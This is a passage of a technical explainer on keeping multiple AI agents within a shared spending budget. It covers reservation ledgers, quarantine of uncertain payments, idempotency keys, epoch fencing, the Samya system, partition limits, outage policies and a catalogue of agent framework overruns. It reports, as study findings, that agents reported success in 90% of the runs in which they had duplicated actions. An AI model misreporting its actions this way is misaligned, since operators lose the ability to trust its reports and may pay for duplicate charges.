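The compiler doesn't check the amounts, so the software still has to test each reservation at run time. The type guarantees only that nobody else is using the allowance being tested.

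Khan's tests support this division of labour. In the experiment that reproduced the race, three careful alternatives, including a Python counter with a proper lock, never overspent in 30 trials each. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust version. Correct code in either language keeps to the limit, but the Rust type also prevents this particular kind of incorrect code from compiling.

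Few existing systems could adopt the type directly, because none of the 21 agent frameworks in Khan's survey is written in Rust. He estimates that the type could have prevented at most about 12 of the 110 entries in his catalogue. He tried it in one Rust framework, where a limit held across several agents running at once.

The compiler's protection also applies only within a single program. If a coordinator sends "$60" to an agent on another machine, the message is only a number, and the receiving program could create two allowances if the message arrives twice. Between machines, the software needs a record of each transfer, such as the Bounded Counter's matrix or a ledger entry with an idempotency key.

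## What happens to a reservation when the reply is lost or an agent crashes?

Zhu and Wang describe how agents can overspend a budget even when the software has divided it correctly. A coordinator with a budget of two payments gives one unit each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. After a timeout, the controlling software assumes that A has crashed and returns A's unit to the coordinator. B spends that unit too, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

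A central ledger can fail in the same way. Here A and B share the usual $100:

| Time | Step | Available in the ledger | Actually charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A reserves $60 and sends its order | $40 | $0 |
| 30 s | No reply has come, so the software releases A's reservation | $100 | $0 |
| 31 s | B reserves $60 and pays | $40 | $60 |
| 45 s | A's order goes through | $40 | $120 |

Both reservations are atomic, and the ledger never shows more than $60 in use. The software's mistake is releasing the money at 30 seconds without knowing whether A's purchase will happen.

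The ledger algorithm described earlier makes this worse because it settles only open reservations. It ignores A's receipt and still shows $40 available, so C could buy its $35 item and bring the total to $155. The software should record A's charge in full, as with late card captures.

### Why a longer timeout doesn't solve it

At 30 seconds, the software has sent an order and received no reply. The order may never have reached the shop, or the shop may be about to charge for it. Zhu and Wang point out that the software cannot distinguish these cases, so no timeout can establish when a refund is safe. A ten-minute timeout would have prevented the overspend in the trace, but it would have failed if A's order had taken eleven minutes.

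Checking the shop's records before releasing the money is better, but it can also go wrong, because an order still on its way is missing from the records, just as a lost order would be. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that if software eventually repeats an order it can't find in the records, a long enough delay to the first order will always produce two orders. Releasing the $60 to B relies on the same evidence, so it carries the same risk.

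Li also ran nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Newer models may do better, though not well enough for a strict limit. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives Li's figures for such delayed requests as 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. The agents' own reports are not a reliable way to detect duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

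Waiting works if the receiver guarantees a maximum processing time. If a payment takes at most 90 seconds to go through and then up to 120 seconds to appear in the records, the software can check after 210 seconds and trust an empty result. But few services publish such a limit, according to Li. In one of Li's tests, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, with a median of about 9 minutes. With the distribution Li used, about 13% of the delayed requests would still be unfinished after an hour.

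### Keeping the money until the outcome is known

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that never releases money just because time has passed. Each agent or group of agents has a ledger for the money assigned to it. If it loses contact with the others, it can safely spend only that money. Every payment goes through a gateway, a service that accepts or rejects the payment and records what happened to it.

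1. In one transaction, the ledger reserves the maximum charge and saves the details of the payment, including its idempotency key. It also places the message in an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out, and marks it as not ready to send.
2. In a second transaction, the ledger moves the money from "reserved" to "quarantined", signs a permit for this exact payment and marks the message as ready.
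3. After that transaction commits, the software sends the message. The gateway checks the permit and records the key when it accepts the payment. If the same message arrives again, the gateway returns the answer it has on record.
4. The ledger keeps the money in quarantine until it learns the outcome or an administrator gives up on finding out.

A reservation can leave quarantine in three ways. If the gateway returns a signed receipt, the ledger charges the actual amount and returns the remainder. If the gateway proves that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later, the ledger returns everything. Otherwise, an administrator can write the money off permanently. A duplicate receipt changes nothing. If another receipt gives a different amount, the ledger rejects it and someone has to investigate.

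Because the ledger saves each step before the next one begins, the software can recover from a crash at any point:

| When A's software crashes | What the ledger shows | What the software does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 commits | No reservation | Nothing |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Money reserved, message not ready | Cancels the message for good, then releases the money |
| After step 2, before sending | Money quarantined | Asks the gateway, because the ledger can't show whether the message left |
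| After the payment, before recording the receipt | Money quarantined | Asks the gateway and settles on its receipt |

This precaution can tie up money unnecessarily. In the third row, A's $60 stays in quarantine although the order was never sent, and B can't use the money until the gateway answers. But if the software sent the message before quarantining the money, a crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no money set aside for it.

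The second and third rows also show why the ledger needs two states where the earlier algorithm had one. Many systems have a clean-up job that releases old reservations. The job can safely cancel messages that are not ready and then release their money, but releasing quarantined money would cause the timeout failure.

If a crash leaves an action without a confirmed result, *Agent libOS* keeps the action's status as "unknown" after the restart. The software can query the provider for a receipt if the provider supports this, but it doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened or simply resend the request.

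### The six states of the budget

Zhu and Wang require the following equation to hold after every step, including a step that ends in a crash:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued
```

| State | What it means | Where the money can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent can reserve it or transfer it | Reserved or in transit |
| In transit | One ledger has given it up and another has not yet accepted it, so neither can spend it | Available to the receiver, or to the sender if they cancel the transfer |
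| Reserved | The ledger has set it aside, and the payment cannot have left yet | Quarantined or available |
| Quarantined | The payment may have left, and the outcome is unknown | Committed, available or forfeited |
| Committed | A receipt confirms the charge | Nowhere |
| Forfeited | An administrator has written it off | Nowhere |

In the next table, the reply to A's $60 order is lost while $35 moves to a separate ledger for C. "Available" is the total across all ledgers.

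| Step | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves $60 | $40 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A's order is ready to send | $40 | $0 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| $35 leaves for C's ledger | $5 | $35 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| C's ledger accepts it | $40 | $0 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| A's timeout passes | $40 | $0 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
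| Either: a receipt shows a charge of $57 | $43 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $57 | $0 |
| Or: the gateway proves there was no payment | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Or: an administrator writes the money off | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60 |

Every row adds up to $100. The timeout doesn't change the ledger, but the software can respond by querying the gateway.

The equation covers only the ledger's own records, which can balance even if they omit a real payment. Zhu and Wang therefore also require each real payment to correspond to exactly one operation in the ledger. If every payment does, and each charge stays within its reservation, the confirmed charges plus the maximum charges of all uncertain payments can't exceed the budget.

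A write-off gives a payment a final status, though it frees none of the $60. If A has crashed, the software can't hand the rest of A's allowance to a replacement until each of A's payments has a final status. If a receipt for $57 turns up later, the software adds a note to the ledger but doesn't return the other $3.

The cost of a write-off depends on the size of the payment. In the earlier example, where each model call has a maximum charge of $0.30, two permanent write-offs would use up $0.60 of a $10 budget. Writing off a single $60 purchase would use up most of a $100 budget.

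### What idempotency keys can and can't do

A's software can safely find out what happened to the $60 order by sending it again with the same idempotency key. If the shop has already charged for the order, it returns the original result. If the first order is still on its way, the shop carries out only the copy that arrives first. Li proves that this works in all the cases that checking can't resolve, as long as the receiver acts on each key only once and returns the original result for repeats.

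Liu and colleagues report that in Li's tests, agents repeated delayed requests with the original key 432 times without creating a duplicate. When every operation accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the second.

A key on the first attempt also protects against duplicates when the network delivers one request twice. In that case the agent sees only a success, so it has no reason to check for a problem. Without keys, the strongest models in Li's tests ended up with duplicates in 74% of such runs.

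Receivers store keys for a limited time. In the service that Liu and colleagues simulated, a key lasts 24 hours and protects only a repeat of the same operation with the same details. If A's software retries after two days, the shop could treat the request as a new order. The software has to resolve the payment before the key expires, or stop retrying and leave the money in quarantine.

It is safer to derive the key from the reservation's identifier and save it before the first attempt, as Zhu and Wang do. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time interval. If the software recalculates this key for each attempt and the interval is an hour, an order sent at 10:59 gets a new key when it is resent at 11:01. A replacement for a crashed agent would also produce a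 different key, because its identity differs. But two orders that an agent deliberately places for the same item in the same hour would share a key, and the shop would ignore the second.

The model shouldn't be responsible for choosing the key. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key, explained the rules and then showed them a second, invalid key. When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid one in only 10 of 40 decisions. It retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in the other 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, but ordinary software can attach the right key every time, whichever model the agent uses. In Li's tests, software that did this on services that always accept keys reached 99% exactly-once success.

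The keys don't enforce the budget, even when software handles them correctly. A and B can each pay $60 with a different valid key, and a receiver that checks only for repeats will accept both. A key also works only with the receiver that stores it, so if A gives up on one shop and orders from another, the second shop can't recognise the purchase as a repeat. The ledger must tie each key to one reservation, one receiver and one maximum charge.

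### Shutting out an old owner

An agent that seems to have crashed may only be slow. If the software gives a replacement the unspent part of that agent's allowance and the original then resumes, both could spend the same money.

An epoch number prevents this. It identifies the current owner of an allowance and increases each time the software replaces that owner. If A's allowance is at epoch 17, the software raises the epoch to 18 before starting the replacement, and the gateway then rejects any new payment marked 17. The gateway has to make this check itself, because if only the ledger has recorded epoch 18, the old A can still send a payment it prepared earlier.

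The new number doesn't cancel payments the gateway has already accepted. If the gateway accepted A's $60 order just before the change, the order can still go through, so the $60 must stay in quarantine. But the epoch change does make a negative answer final. Without it, the gateway could report that it has no record of the payment, then accept the delayed request a second later. If the gateway still has no record of the order after blocking epoch 17, it will never accept it, and the ledger can release the money.

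### What a refund can repair

The operator could also allow the overspend and reverse one of the purchases afterwards. Software engineers call a sequence of steps with planned reversals a saga. If A and B have both paid $60 and B's shop gives a full refund, final spending is $60.

Until the refund arrives, though, the agents have spent $120 from a $100 budget. Zhu and Wang add that a reversal can fail, cost money or leave part of the loss unrecovered, such as a non-refundable delivery fee. Li counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate for the same reason. The reply to a refund request can also get lost, so the request needs its own key and record. Refunds may still be good enough for goods that are easy to return if the operator only cares about the final bill.

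### The model checking and crash tests

Zhu and Wang support their written proofs with two kinds of test. For the first, they described the protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to explore every state the description allows. The main model, with two units of budget, two actors and two epochs, had 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the program found a counterexample at a search depth of 4.

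The main model places each unit of budget in exactly one state by design, so it can't detect duplicated units, and the written proof has to rule them out. A second, much smaller model with 21 states can represent duplicates. No duplicates occurred under the proper protocol, but weakening the checks on merging budgets turned four units into eight.

For the second kind of test, they built a prototype with a ledger and a gateway running as separate processes, each with its own SQLite database. They ran ten scenarios with a budget of $100 and two calls, and killed processes nine times at chosen points, such as just before or after a commit. A separate checker examined 313 log records and found no violations. It did catch the failure in an eleventh scenario, where the software refunded money after a timeout.

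These tests are good evidence that the steps are in the right order and that refunding after a timeout is unsafe, but much weaker evidence about a real deployment. The prototype did not move money between ledgers or merge budgets, and the tests involved no real payment provider. The researchers chose when each crash happened, so the results don't indicate how often failures would occur in practice. Both researchers work for Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents, and they haven't published the code.

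### Whether a real shop can meet the requirements

The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the gateway. The operator therefore has to keep card numbers away from the agent and block other ways around the gateway, such as a browser that is already logged in to a shop or a tool that calls another paid tool.

The gateway also has to determine whether a payment went through. If the operator places its own gateway in front of an ordinary online shop, the shop's reply to the gateway can get lost, which leaves the gateway with the same problem the agent had. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a client can't fix this alone. The receiver has to save a record of each payment together with the payment itself, and make that record available.

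They distinguish three kinds of receiver:

| What the receiver offers | What the operator can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Idempotency keys, rejection of old epochs and a way to query results | Real charges stay within the budget, and the ledger can resolve lost replies |
| Receipts only | The ledger makes no unsafe refunds, but some money may stay in quarantine forever |
| Only the agent's own report | The ledger's records add up, but real charges may differ |

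Most ordinary shops probably belong in the second row. A single-use card brings them closer to the first, because cancelling the card blocks new authorizations much as a new epoch blocks new payments. They still don't fully belong in the first row, because merchants can sometimes collect without an authorization.

The receiver must also report truthfully. If it charges $60 and sends a receipt for $0, the ledger returns the whole reservation and its equation still balances. A signature doesn't help because it identifies the sender without verifying the amount. As with model providers that underreport usage, the operator has to check the ledger against the actual bills.

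A faulty or malicious agent can also tie up the whole budget in quarantine by starting payments and never reporting their results. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each agent can reserve. The operator should display quarantined money separately, so that $60 in quarantine doesn't look like $60 spent.

### When a reservation can safely expire

Without an expiry time, one crashed agent could block $60 indefinitely. Expiry is safe while the payment message is still in the outbox, as long as the ledger makes the message permanently unsendable before releasing the money. Once the message may have left, letting the reservation expire carries the same risk as refunding after a timeout. Card issuers accept this risk by letting a hold expire even though the merchant may still collect. Visa allows merchants between 5 and 30 days for most purchases.

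If the ledger releases reserved money after a payment has been sent, the agents can exceed the limit by at most the total of the released reservations whose payments later go through. An operator could set money aside for those late charges, but covering the worst case would tie up as much money as leaving the reservations in quarantine, so expiry frees money only if the operator accepts some chance of overspending.

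That chance is easier to accept for small payments. Suppose 20 model calls have lost their replies, each with a $0.30 reservation and a usual cost of $0.05, and one in ten will still produce a charge. Releasing all 20 reservations frees $6 and leads to late charges of about $0.10 on average and $6 at most. At the same odds, releasing A's $60 reservation carries a one-in-ten chance of a $60 charge that the ledger no longer covers. For a purchase that size, someone should contact the shop at the expiry time, and the money should stay in quarantine until the shop answers.

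## What do these checks cost in latency and availability?

An agent that uses a central ledger can't pay until its request has reached the ledger and the reply has come back. The request may also queue behind others for the same balance, and the ledger may have to copy the reservation to other sites before it replies.

Copying each reservation to a standby server before replying keeps a server failure from causing overspending. Suppose the ledger reserves $60 for A, replies immediately and then fails. If the standby takes over without a copy of that reservation, it shows $100 available and lets B spend $60 too.

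Distance sets a minimum time for sending requests and copying data between machines. In the Bounded Counter tests, a round trip between Europe and the eastern United States took about 96 ms. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, which ran on one machine, the median request took between 10 and 12 ms, including the time to start a database program.

### How many purchases one balance can handle

If the database locks the balance until each commit finishes, and each commit takes *s* seconds, the balance can change at most 1/*s* times per second. *Samya* (Maiyya, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) applies this limit to Spanner, Google's multi-region database. It quotes a mean commit time of 17 ms and a tail of 75 ms, which give limits of 58.8 and 13.3 commits per second. The lower limit would apply only if every commit were as slow as the slowest few.

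Those commit times come from a 2013 paper on Spanner. *Bonspiel* (Cui, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that protocols have improved since then. A transaction across several regions needed three long-distance round trips to commit in Spanner, but needs only 1 to 1.5 in R4, a design from 2024. Even a transaction on data from a single region holds its locks for one long-distance round trip, because the database must copy its log to the other regions. If that trip takes 80 ms, one balance can change at most 12.5 times a second. The old figures are therefore still a reasonable guide for a ledger with distant copies.

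A purchase usually needs two commits, one to reserve the money and one to settle. The next table shows how many agents one balance could support if each agent makes 20-second model calls one after another.

| Commit time | Commits per second | Model calls per second | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 17 ms | 59 | 29 | 588 |
| 75 ms | 13 | 6.7 | 133 |
| 160 ms | 6.3 | 3.1 | 62 |

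These are upper limits, and long queues form before a ledger reaches them. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time *s*, the average wait in the queue is *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the share of the time that the ledger is busy. With 17 ms commits, this wait is 9 ms at 30 requests a second, 48 ms at 50 and about 600 ms at 58. In a burst of 100 simultaneous requests, the last agent waits 1.7 seconds for its answer.

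A queue can also slow the database itself. *TXSQL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a database that Tencent developed from MySQL, reports a test of MySQL with 1,024 transactions updating the same row at once. MySQL completed less work than when it ran the transactions one at a time, because each one triggered a search for deadlocks and the search took longer as the queue grew.

Tencent first queued transactions before they requested the lock and replaced the deadlock search with a timeout. This helped less once the database also had to copy each commit to a standby server, because every transaction then held its lock longer. The second remedy, group locking, takes the lock once for a group of updates to a busy row. Each update works from the previous one's result without waiting for it to commit. Wang and colleagues report up to 6.5 times the performance of other methods and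 up to 22.3 times that of other database systems. The limit of 1/*s* therefore applies to databases that commit changes to a row one by one.

However, group locking supports only one busy row per transaction, and a transaction that checks both a team limit and a company limit may have two. In the hierarchy that Maiyya and colleagues describe, a single team might make hundreds of updates a second while the total for the whole customer receives thousands.

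Operators can avoid most of this load by handing out quotas. With the $1 quotas from the earlier example, the same ledger could serve roughly 30 times as many agents.

### How the delay compares with a model call or a checkout

The delay is too short to matter for most agents. A 100 ms reservation adds 0.5% to a 20-second model call, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the settlement. Asking the provider to count the tokens in a prompt takes about ten times as long as that reservation. Checking out at an online shop also takes an agent several seconds or more, because it has to load pages and fill in forms.

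The exception is an agent that makes many short, cheap calls. Adding a 100 ms reservation to a 50 ms paid lookup triples the total time. Such agents should use quotas, which are also easy to grant because each call costs so little.

Some transactions take much longer than average. Cui and colleagues measured the latency that 99.9% of transactions stay below. In the older systems it was several seconds, and in some tests more than ten. Much of this time was spent on failed attempts, when a transaction conflicted with another and had to restart. Their design, Bonspiel, kept this latency to 1.8 seconds on TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing. These transactions were more complicated than one update to a budget row, so a ledger should be faster. Its timeout should still allow for an occasional slow response, or the software will assume the ledger has failed when it is only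 busy.

### How Samya divides a busy balance

Samya stores part of a limit at each of several sites, so most requests need no long-distance message. Its designers built it to track how many cloud resources a customer uses, and suggest stock counts and billing as other uses. Each site records how many tokens, or units of the limit, it has left. Clients can acquire or return tokens, and the total acquired must never exceed the limit.

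A request goes to the nearest site, or to another if that one has failed or is overloaded. If the site has enough tokens, it subtracts them and answers. It then predicts demand for the next few minutes. The site starts a redistribution if the forecast shows a shortage or if a request arrives that it can't cover.

The sites have to agree on who has what before they can move anything. Samya uses a consensus protocol called Avantan, which lets the sites settle on a single answer even if some of them crash:

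1. The site that needs tokens proposes itself as leader, using a higher number than any earlier round it knows of.
2. Each site that accepts replies with the tokens it has left and the tokens it wants. It puts new requests on hold until the round is over.
3. The leader waits for replies from a majority, combines them into one list and sends the list out.
4. The sites store the list and confirm that they have it.
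5. Once a majority has confirmed, the leader announces the decision. Every site then applies the same calculation to the same list.

If the leader fails, another site can take over and finish the round with any list that a site has stored. If a majority of sites becomes unreachable after the leader has sent out the list, the remaining sites have to stop until enough sites return. If the leader never got a majority, it abandons the round and every site continues with the tokens it has.

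A second version of Avantan doesn't need a majority of sites. The leader stops collecting replies once the sites that have answered hold the tokens it needs, and all of those sites must then confirm. Separate groups of sites can redistribute tokens at the same time, even when the network has split.

The calculation adds up the tokens that the participating sites have left, grants what each site requests and divides the rest equally. Suppose the sites serving A, B and C have $100 between them, and A requests $60. A's site receives the $60 and a third of the remaining $40. If the requests exceed the total, Samya rejects the smallest first, to use as many tokens as possible. If A requests $60, C requests $35 and B requests $10, it rejects B's request, and the agents can spend $95.

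The published pseudocode contains an error here. When it rejects a request, it adds that site's tokens to the spare total a second time. If three sites each had a third of $100 and each wanted $60, the pseudocode would give them about $67 each, or $200 in total. Maiyya and colleagues state that the calculation keeps to the limit, so this is probably a slip in the write-up. Their two theorems don't cover the calculation, since they prove only that the sites agree on the same list. An implementation should instead subtract the rejected request from the total wanted.

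### What the Samya tests found

Maiyya and colleagues ran Samya on Google's cloud with one server and one client in each of five regions: the western United States, Asia, Europe, Australia and South America. The requests came from a month of real data on customers creating and deleting virtual machines in one region of Microsoft's Azure. The researchers sped the data up 60 times to put more load on the balance, and shifted it for each region to imitate different time zones. The limit was 5,000 machines, so each region started with 1,000 tokens. A one-hour run produced about 820,000 requests, or about 228 a second, each to take or return one token.

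The Samya paper compares two versions of Samya with three other systems. MultiPaxSys is the paper's own imitation of Spanner, CockroachDB is a widely available database, and the third system divides the limit equally among sites and lets a site that runs out borrow from the others. The table shows how long requests took.

| System | 90% finished within | 95% finished within | 99% finished within |
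|---|---|---|---|
| Samya, majority version | 1.4 ms | 10.2 ms | 65.1 ms |
| Samya, version without a majority | 2.9 ms | 37.3 ms | 97.3 ms |
| Equal division with borrowing | 3.5 ms | 59.6 ms | 213.9 ms |
| MultiPaxSys | 126.8 ms | 172.7 ms | 276.3 ms |
| CockroachDB | 158.7 ms | 184.2 ms | 351.4 ms |

Samya committed 16 to 18 times as many transactions as MultiPaxSys and CockroachDB. The system that divided the limit equally committed 11 times as many, so most of the improvement came from that division. The researchers didn't test Spanner itself or the Bounded Counter.

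The majority version was faster, although its leader has to wait for more replies. It rebalanced more sites each time and needed 208 redistributions in the hour, compared with 792 for the other version.

Redistribution raised Samya's throughput by about 14% over a version in which each site rejected requests once its own tokens ran out. Samya was only 3.5% to 4% slower than a version with no limit. In a separate test, prediction made Samya about 1.4 times as fast. If the two tests are comparable, redistribution without prediction would have had only about 81% of the throughput of the version without redistribution (1.14 ÷ 1.4). This is plausible because sites put requests on hold during each redistribution.

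A conventional database like MultiPaxSys does better than Samya when agents mostly read the balance. Samya has to query every site to find the total, while MultiPaxSys can read it in one place. MultiPaxSys outperformed Samya when reads made up more than about 65% of requests. An agent that reads the shared balance four times for every purchase would reach 67%, since each purchase needs two writes.

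Samya's advantage was also much smaller with less traffic. With requests at their original speed, it committed 43% more transactions than MultiPaxSys, rather than 16 to 18 times as many. Like the Bounded Counter's tests, Samya's used small requests against a large limit, so they provide little evidence about $60 purchases from a $100 budget.

### Why two isolated sites can't both spend the last of the money

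Agents on both sides of a network partition can keep spending safely only if the money was divided between them before the partition. Zhu and Wang prove this for a budget with one unit left. That unit can be a $60 purchase when the budget is $100, since only one such purchase fits.

Their proof has three conditions. First, messages can take any length of time, and the network may split. Second, nobody has assigned the remaining unit to either side before the split. Third, each side must approve a request for that unit using only its own records, without waiting to hear from the other.

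Suppose A and B are on different sides of the split, and both know that one $60 purchase fits. There are three cases to compare:

1. Only A asks to spend. A's side must approve.
2. Only B asks to spend. B's side must approve.
3. Both ask. No message has crossed the split, so A's side has exactly the same information as in the first case and approves. B's side has the same information as in the second case and also approves. The agents spend $120.

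The argument doesn't depend on crashes or lost data, so more reliable machines can't avoid the problem. Random choices don't help either. If A's side sometimes approves in the first case and B's side sometimes approves in the second, both will approve in some runs of the third.

A system that keeps to the limit therefore has to give up the second or third condition. It can assign the money to one side before the split, or make at least one side refuse or wait. Databases such as Spanner let the side with a majority of the copies continue. When Maiyya and colleagues separated three sites from the other two, MultiPaxSys worked only on the side with three, while Samya kept working on both sides with the tokens each already had.

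If two groups of agents lose contact, each can safely keep spending money assigned to it beforehand, but they can't safely divide the remaining budget afterwards. Suppose each group may spend half of the last balance it recorded. If group B has just spent $60 from a shared balance of $100 and group A's record still shows $100, group A will allow itself $50 when only $40 is left.

### What agents should do while the ledger is unreachable

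An operator has to decide in advance what the software does when it can't reach the ledger. It can fail closed and refuse all new purchases, fail open and allow them, or let each agent spend a local allowance. The table shows the result of each option if no agent has spent anything yet and A, B and C each try to make a $60 purchase. The $35 item would also work for C.

| Policy | Purchases during the outage | Total charged | Overspend |
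|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | None | $0 | $0 |
| Fail open | All three at $60 | $180 | $80 |
| Local allowances of $33.33 each | None | $0 | $0 |
| Local allowances of $60 for A and $40 for C | A's at $60 and C's at $35 | $95 | $0 |

Failing closed is the right default for a strict limit, so new requests have to wait while the ledger is down. If the ledger is down 0.1% of the time, they are blocked for about 43 minutes a month. Agents can still make a purchase during an outage if the ledger has already reserved the money and cleared the payment for sending. The software can save the receipts and settle later.

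If a request to the ledger times out, the software should retry with the same reservation identifier, or A could end up with $60 reserved twice.

Failing open removes the limit for as long as the outage lasts. If agents normally request $2 of purchases a minute and the budget is already empty, a seven-hour outage allows $840 of overspending. The software also has to record purchases itself during the outage and add them to the ledger afterwards. Operators may fail open without choosing to, because card networks can approve purchases on behalf of an issuer that doesn't respond.

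An operator could limit overspending during an outage by allowing each agent a fixed amount. If three agents get $5 each, the overspend is at most $15. If the operator subtracts that $15 from the shared budget beforehand, there is no overspend, and each agent's $5 becomes a local allowance. Zhu and Wang suggest keeping small emergency reserves like these in several places and moving money before a planned disconnection.

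This kind of check can fail even at large, well-run services. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's Service Control, which checks customers' quotas and policies, began crashing in every region. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that someone had added a policy with blank fields, which the system copied around the world within seconds. The faulty code had been installed region by region as a precaution, but it didn't run until that policy arrived. Replicating a ledger across regions protects it against the loss of one region, but can also spread a bad record to all of them.

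The effects of the Google outage lasted from just before 11 am until after 6 pm Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Restarting caused part of the delay, because the servers all contacted the same infrastructure at once and overloaded it. Agents waiting for a budget ledger could overload it in the same way. If commits run one at a time and each takes 17 ms, 1,000 agents that retry together need 17 seconds to get through, and longer if some give up and retry before then. Their software should wait a random time before each attempt, and longer after each failure.

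Google planned to make Service Control fail open, according to the copy of its incident report published by Ventrata, a customer. Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because the provider can absorb some extra traffic for a few hours, but it is a poor model for a budget, because every purchase the software lets through spends money.

### The mechanisms compared

The table assumes that each reservation covers the maximum charge, that agents can't pay any other way, and that the software keeps money reserved while a payment's outcome is unknown. Authorization holds don't meet the first two conditions, because the merchant controls the final charge and can sometimes collect without a hold.

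| Mechanism | Added delay | Behaviour in an outage | Stranded budget | Possible overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central ledger at one site, failing closed | One round trip and any queue | Refuses new purchases | Open reservations | None |
| Central ledger with copies in several regions, failing closed | The same, plus about one round trip between regions | The side with a majority continues and the other refuses | Open reservations | None |
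| Central ledger, failing open | As above, plus a timeout during an outage | Allows every purchase | Open reservations | Whatever agents spend beyond the remaining budget before the ledger returns |
| Card authorization hold | Usually none beyond the card payment itself | The network may approve purchases for the issuer | Holds that merchants haven't collected or reversed | Charges that are late, larger than the hold or made without one |
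| Quotas from a central ledger | One round trip per renewal | Agents use up their quotas, then stop | Unused parts of quotas | None, if agents stop when the quota runs out |
| Fixed shares | A local check | Agents keep spending their own shares | Any share whose agent has nothing to buy, or that is too small for a purchase | None |
| Shares that sites can transfer, as in the Bounded Counter and Samya | A local check, or a transfer between sites when one runs short | Sites spend what they have, but can't move money across a partition | Money at the wrong site until a transfer succeeds | None |

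## Do current agent frameworks and gateways hold a shared limit?

Most agent frameworks and gateways don't strictly enforce a shared limit. An agent framework is a library for building agents, and a gateway is a server that forwards agents' requests to model providers. Either can check a budget before a call goes out, but many add up the cost only after the reply arrives, and some count steps instead of money. The LiteLLM gateway now reserves the maximum charge before most calls.

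### What Khan's catalogue contains

Khan built his catalogue of budget problems from public bug reports on GitHub. He chose agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. He searched these projects' reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 entries from 21 projects. Each entry had to include a loss in dollars or tokens, a specific cause, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

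He counts 63 of the entries as confirmed overruns. The other 47 consist of 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. In the most expensive overrun, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A second rater coded the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Both chose from four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. They agreed on 89% of the entries, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

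That result doesn't directly support the figure of 63, because none of the four labels means "confirmed overrun". The two bug labels cover 82 entries, so Khan must have made a further judgement that the raters' comparison didn't test. His account of the collection also has a gap. He dates the two main rounds, which supplied 109 of the 110 entries, to summer and autumn 2025, yet 15 entries are from 2026.

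The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44 across eight groups. Khan assigns 11 of the 110 entries, from six frameworks, to concurrent delegation, where a parent agent hands work to several others at once. He doesn't say how many of the 11 are among the 63 confirmed overruns, and he notes that this group is hard to distinguish from retry loops.

### Why complaints can't show how common overruns are

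Estimating how often agents overspend would require knowing how many ran without overspending, but the sixty-three reports could come from a thousand deployments or a million. Khan also chose projects partly because they had such reports, so overruns in them show only that the problem recurs.

Many overruns never become public complaints, because somebody has to notice the charge, trace it to the framework and report it. A race that adds a few cents to a bill would probably go unnoticed. The catalogue also leaves out reports in other languages and closed products such as Cursor. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of projects and users grew too, and Khan doesn't treat the rise as a trend.

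He also writes that he found no case of software preventing an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence of how well the software works, because users rarely complain about an overrun that didn't happen.

Khan reduced the selection problem by choosing 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget terms. He collected 3,461 reports, read 186 of them and found budget problems in 12 of the projects. This is better evidence that the problem is widespread among popular projects, although only one person classified the reports. It doesn't show how often budgets fail, because a project with hundreds of bug reports is likely to have at least one about cost even if overruns are rare.

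### The race experiment

Khan reproduced the delegation race in a small program in which three child agents start at once and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The software estimates each call at 31 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and the call actually costs 23. He ran 30 trials of each version:

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Mean spending | Trials that overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
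| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |

In the unlocked version, Python switches to the next child while one waits for the model, so all three check the 60-unit budget before any of them records a cost. Together they spend 69 units, which is 9 over budget.

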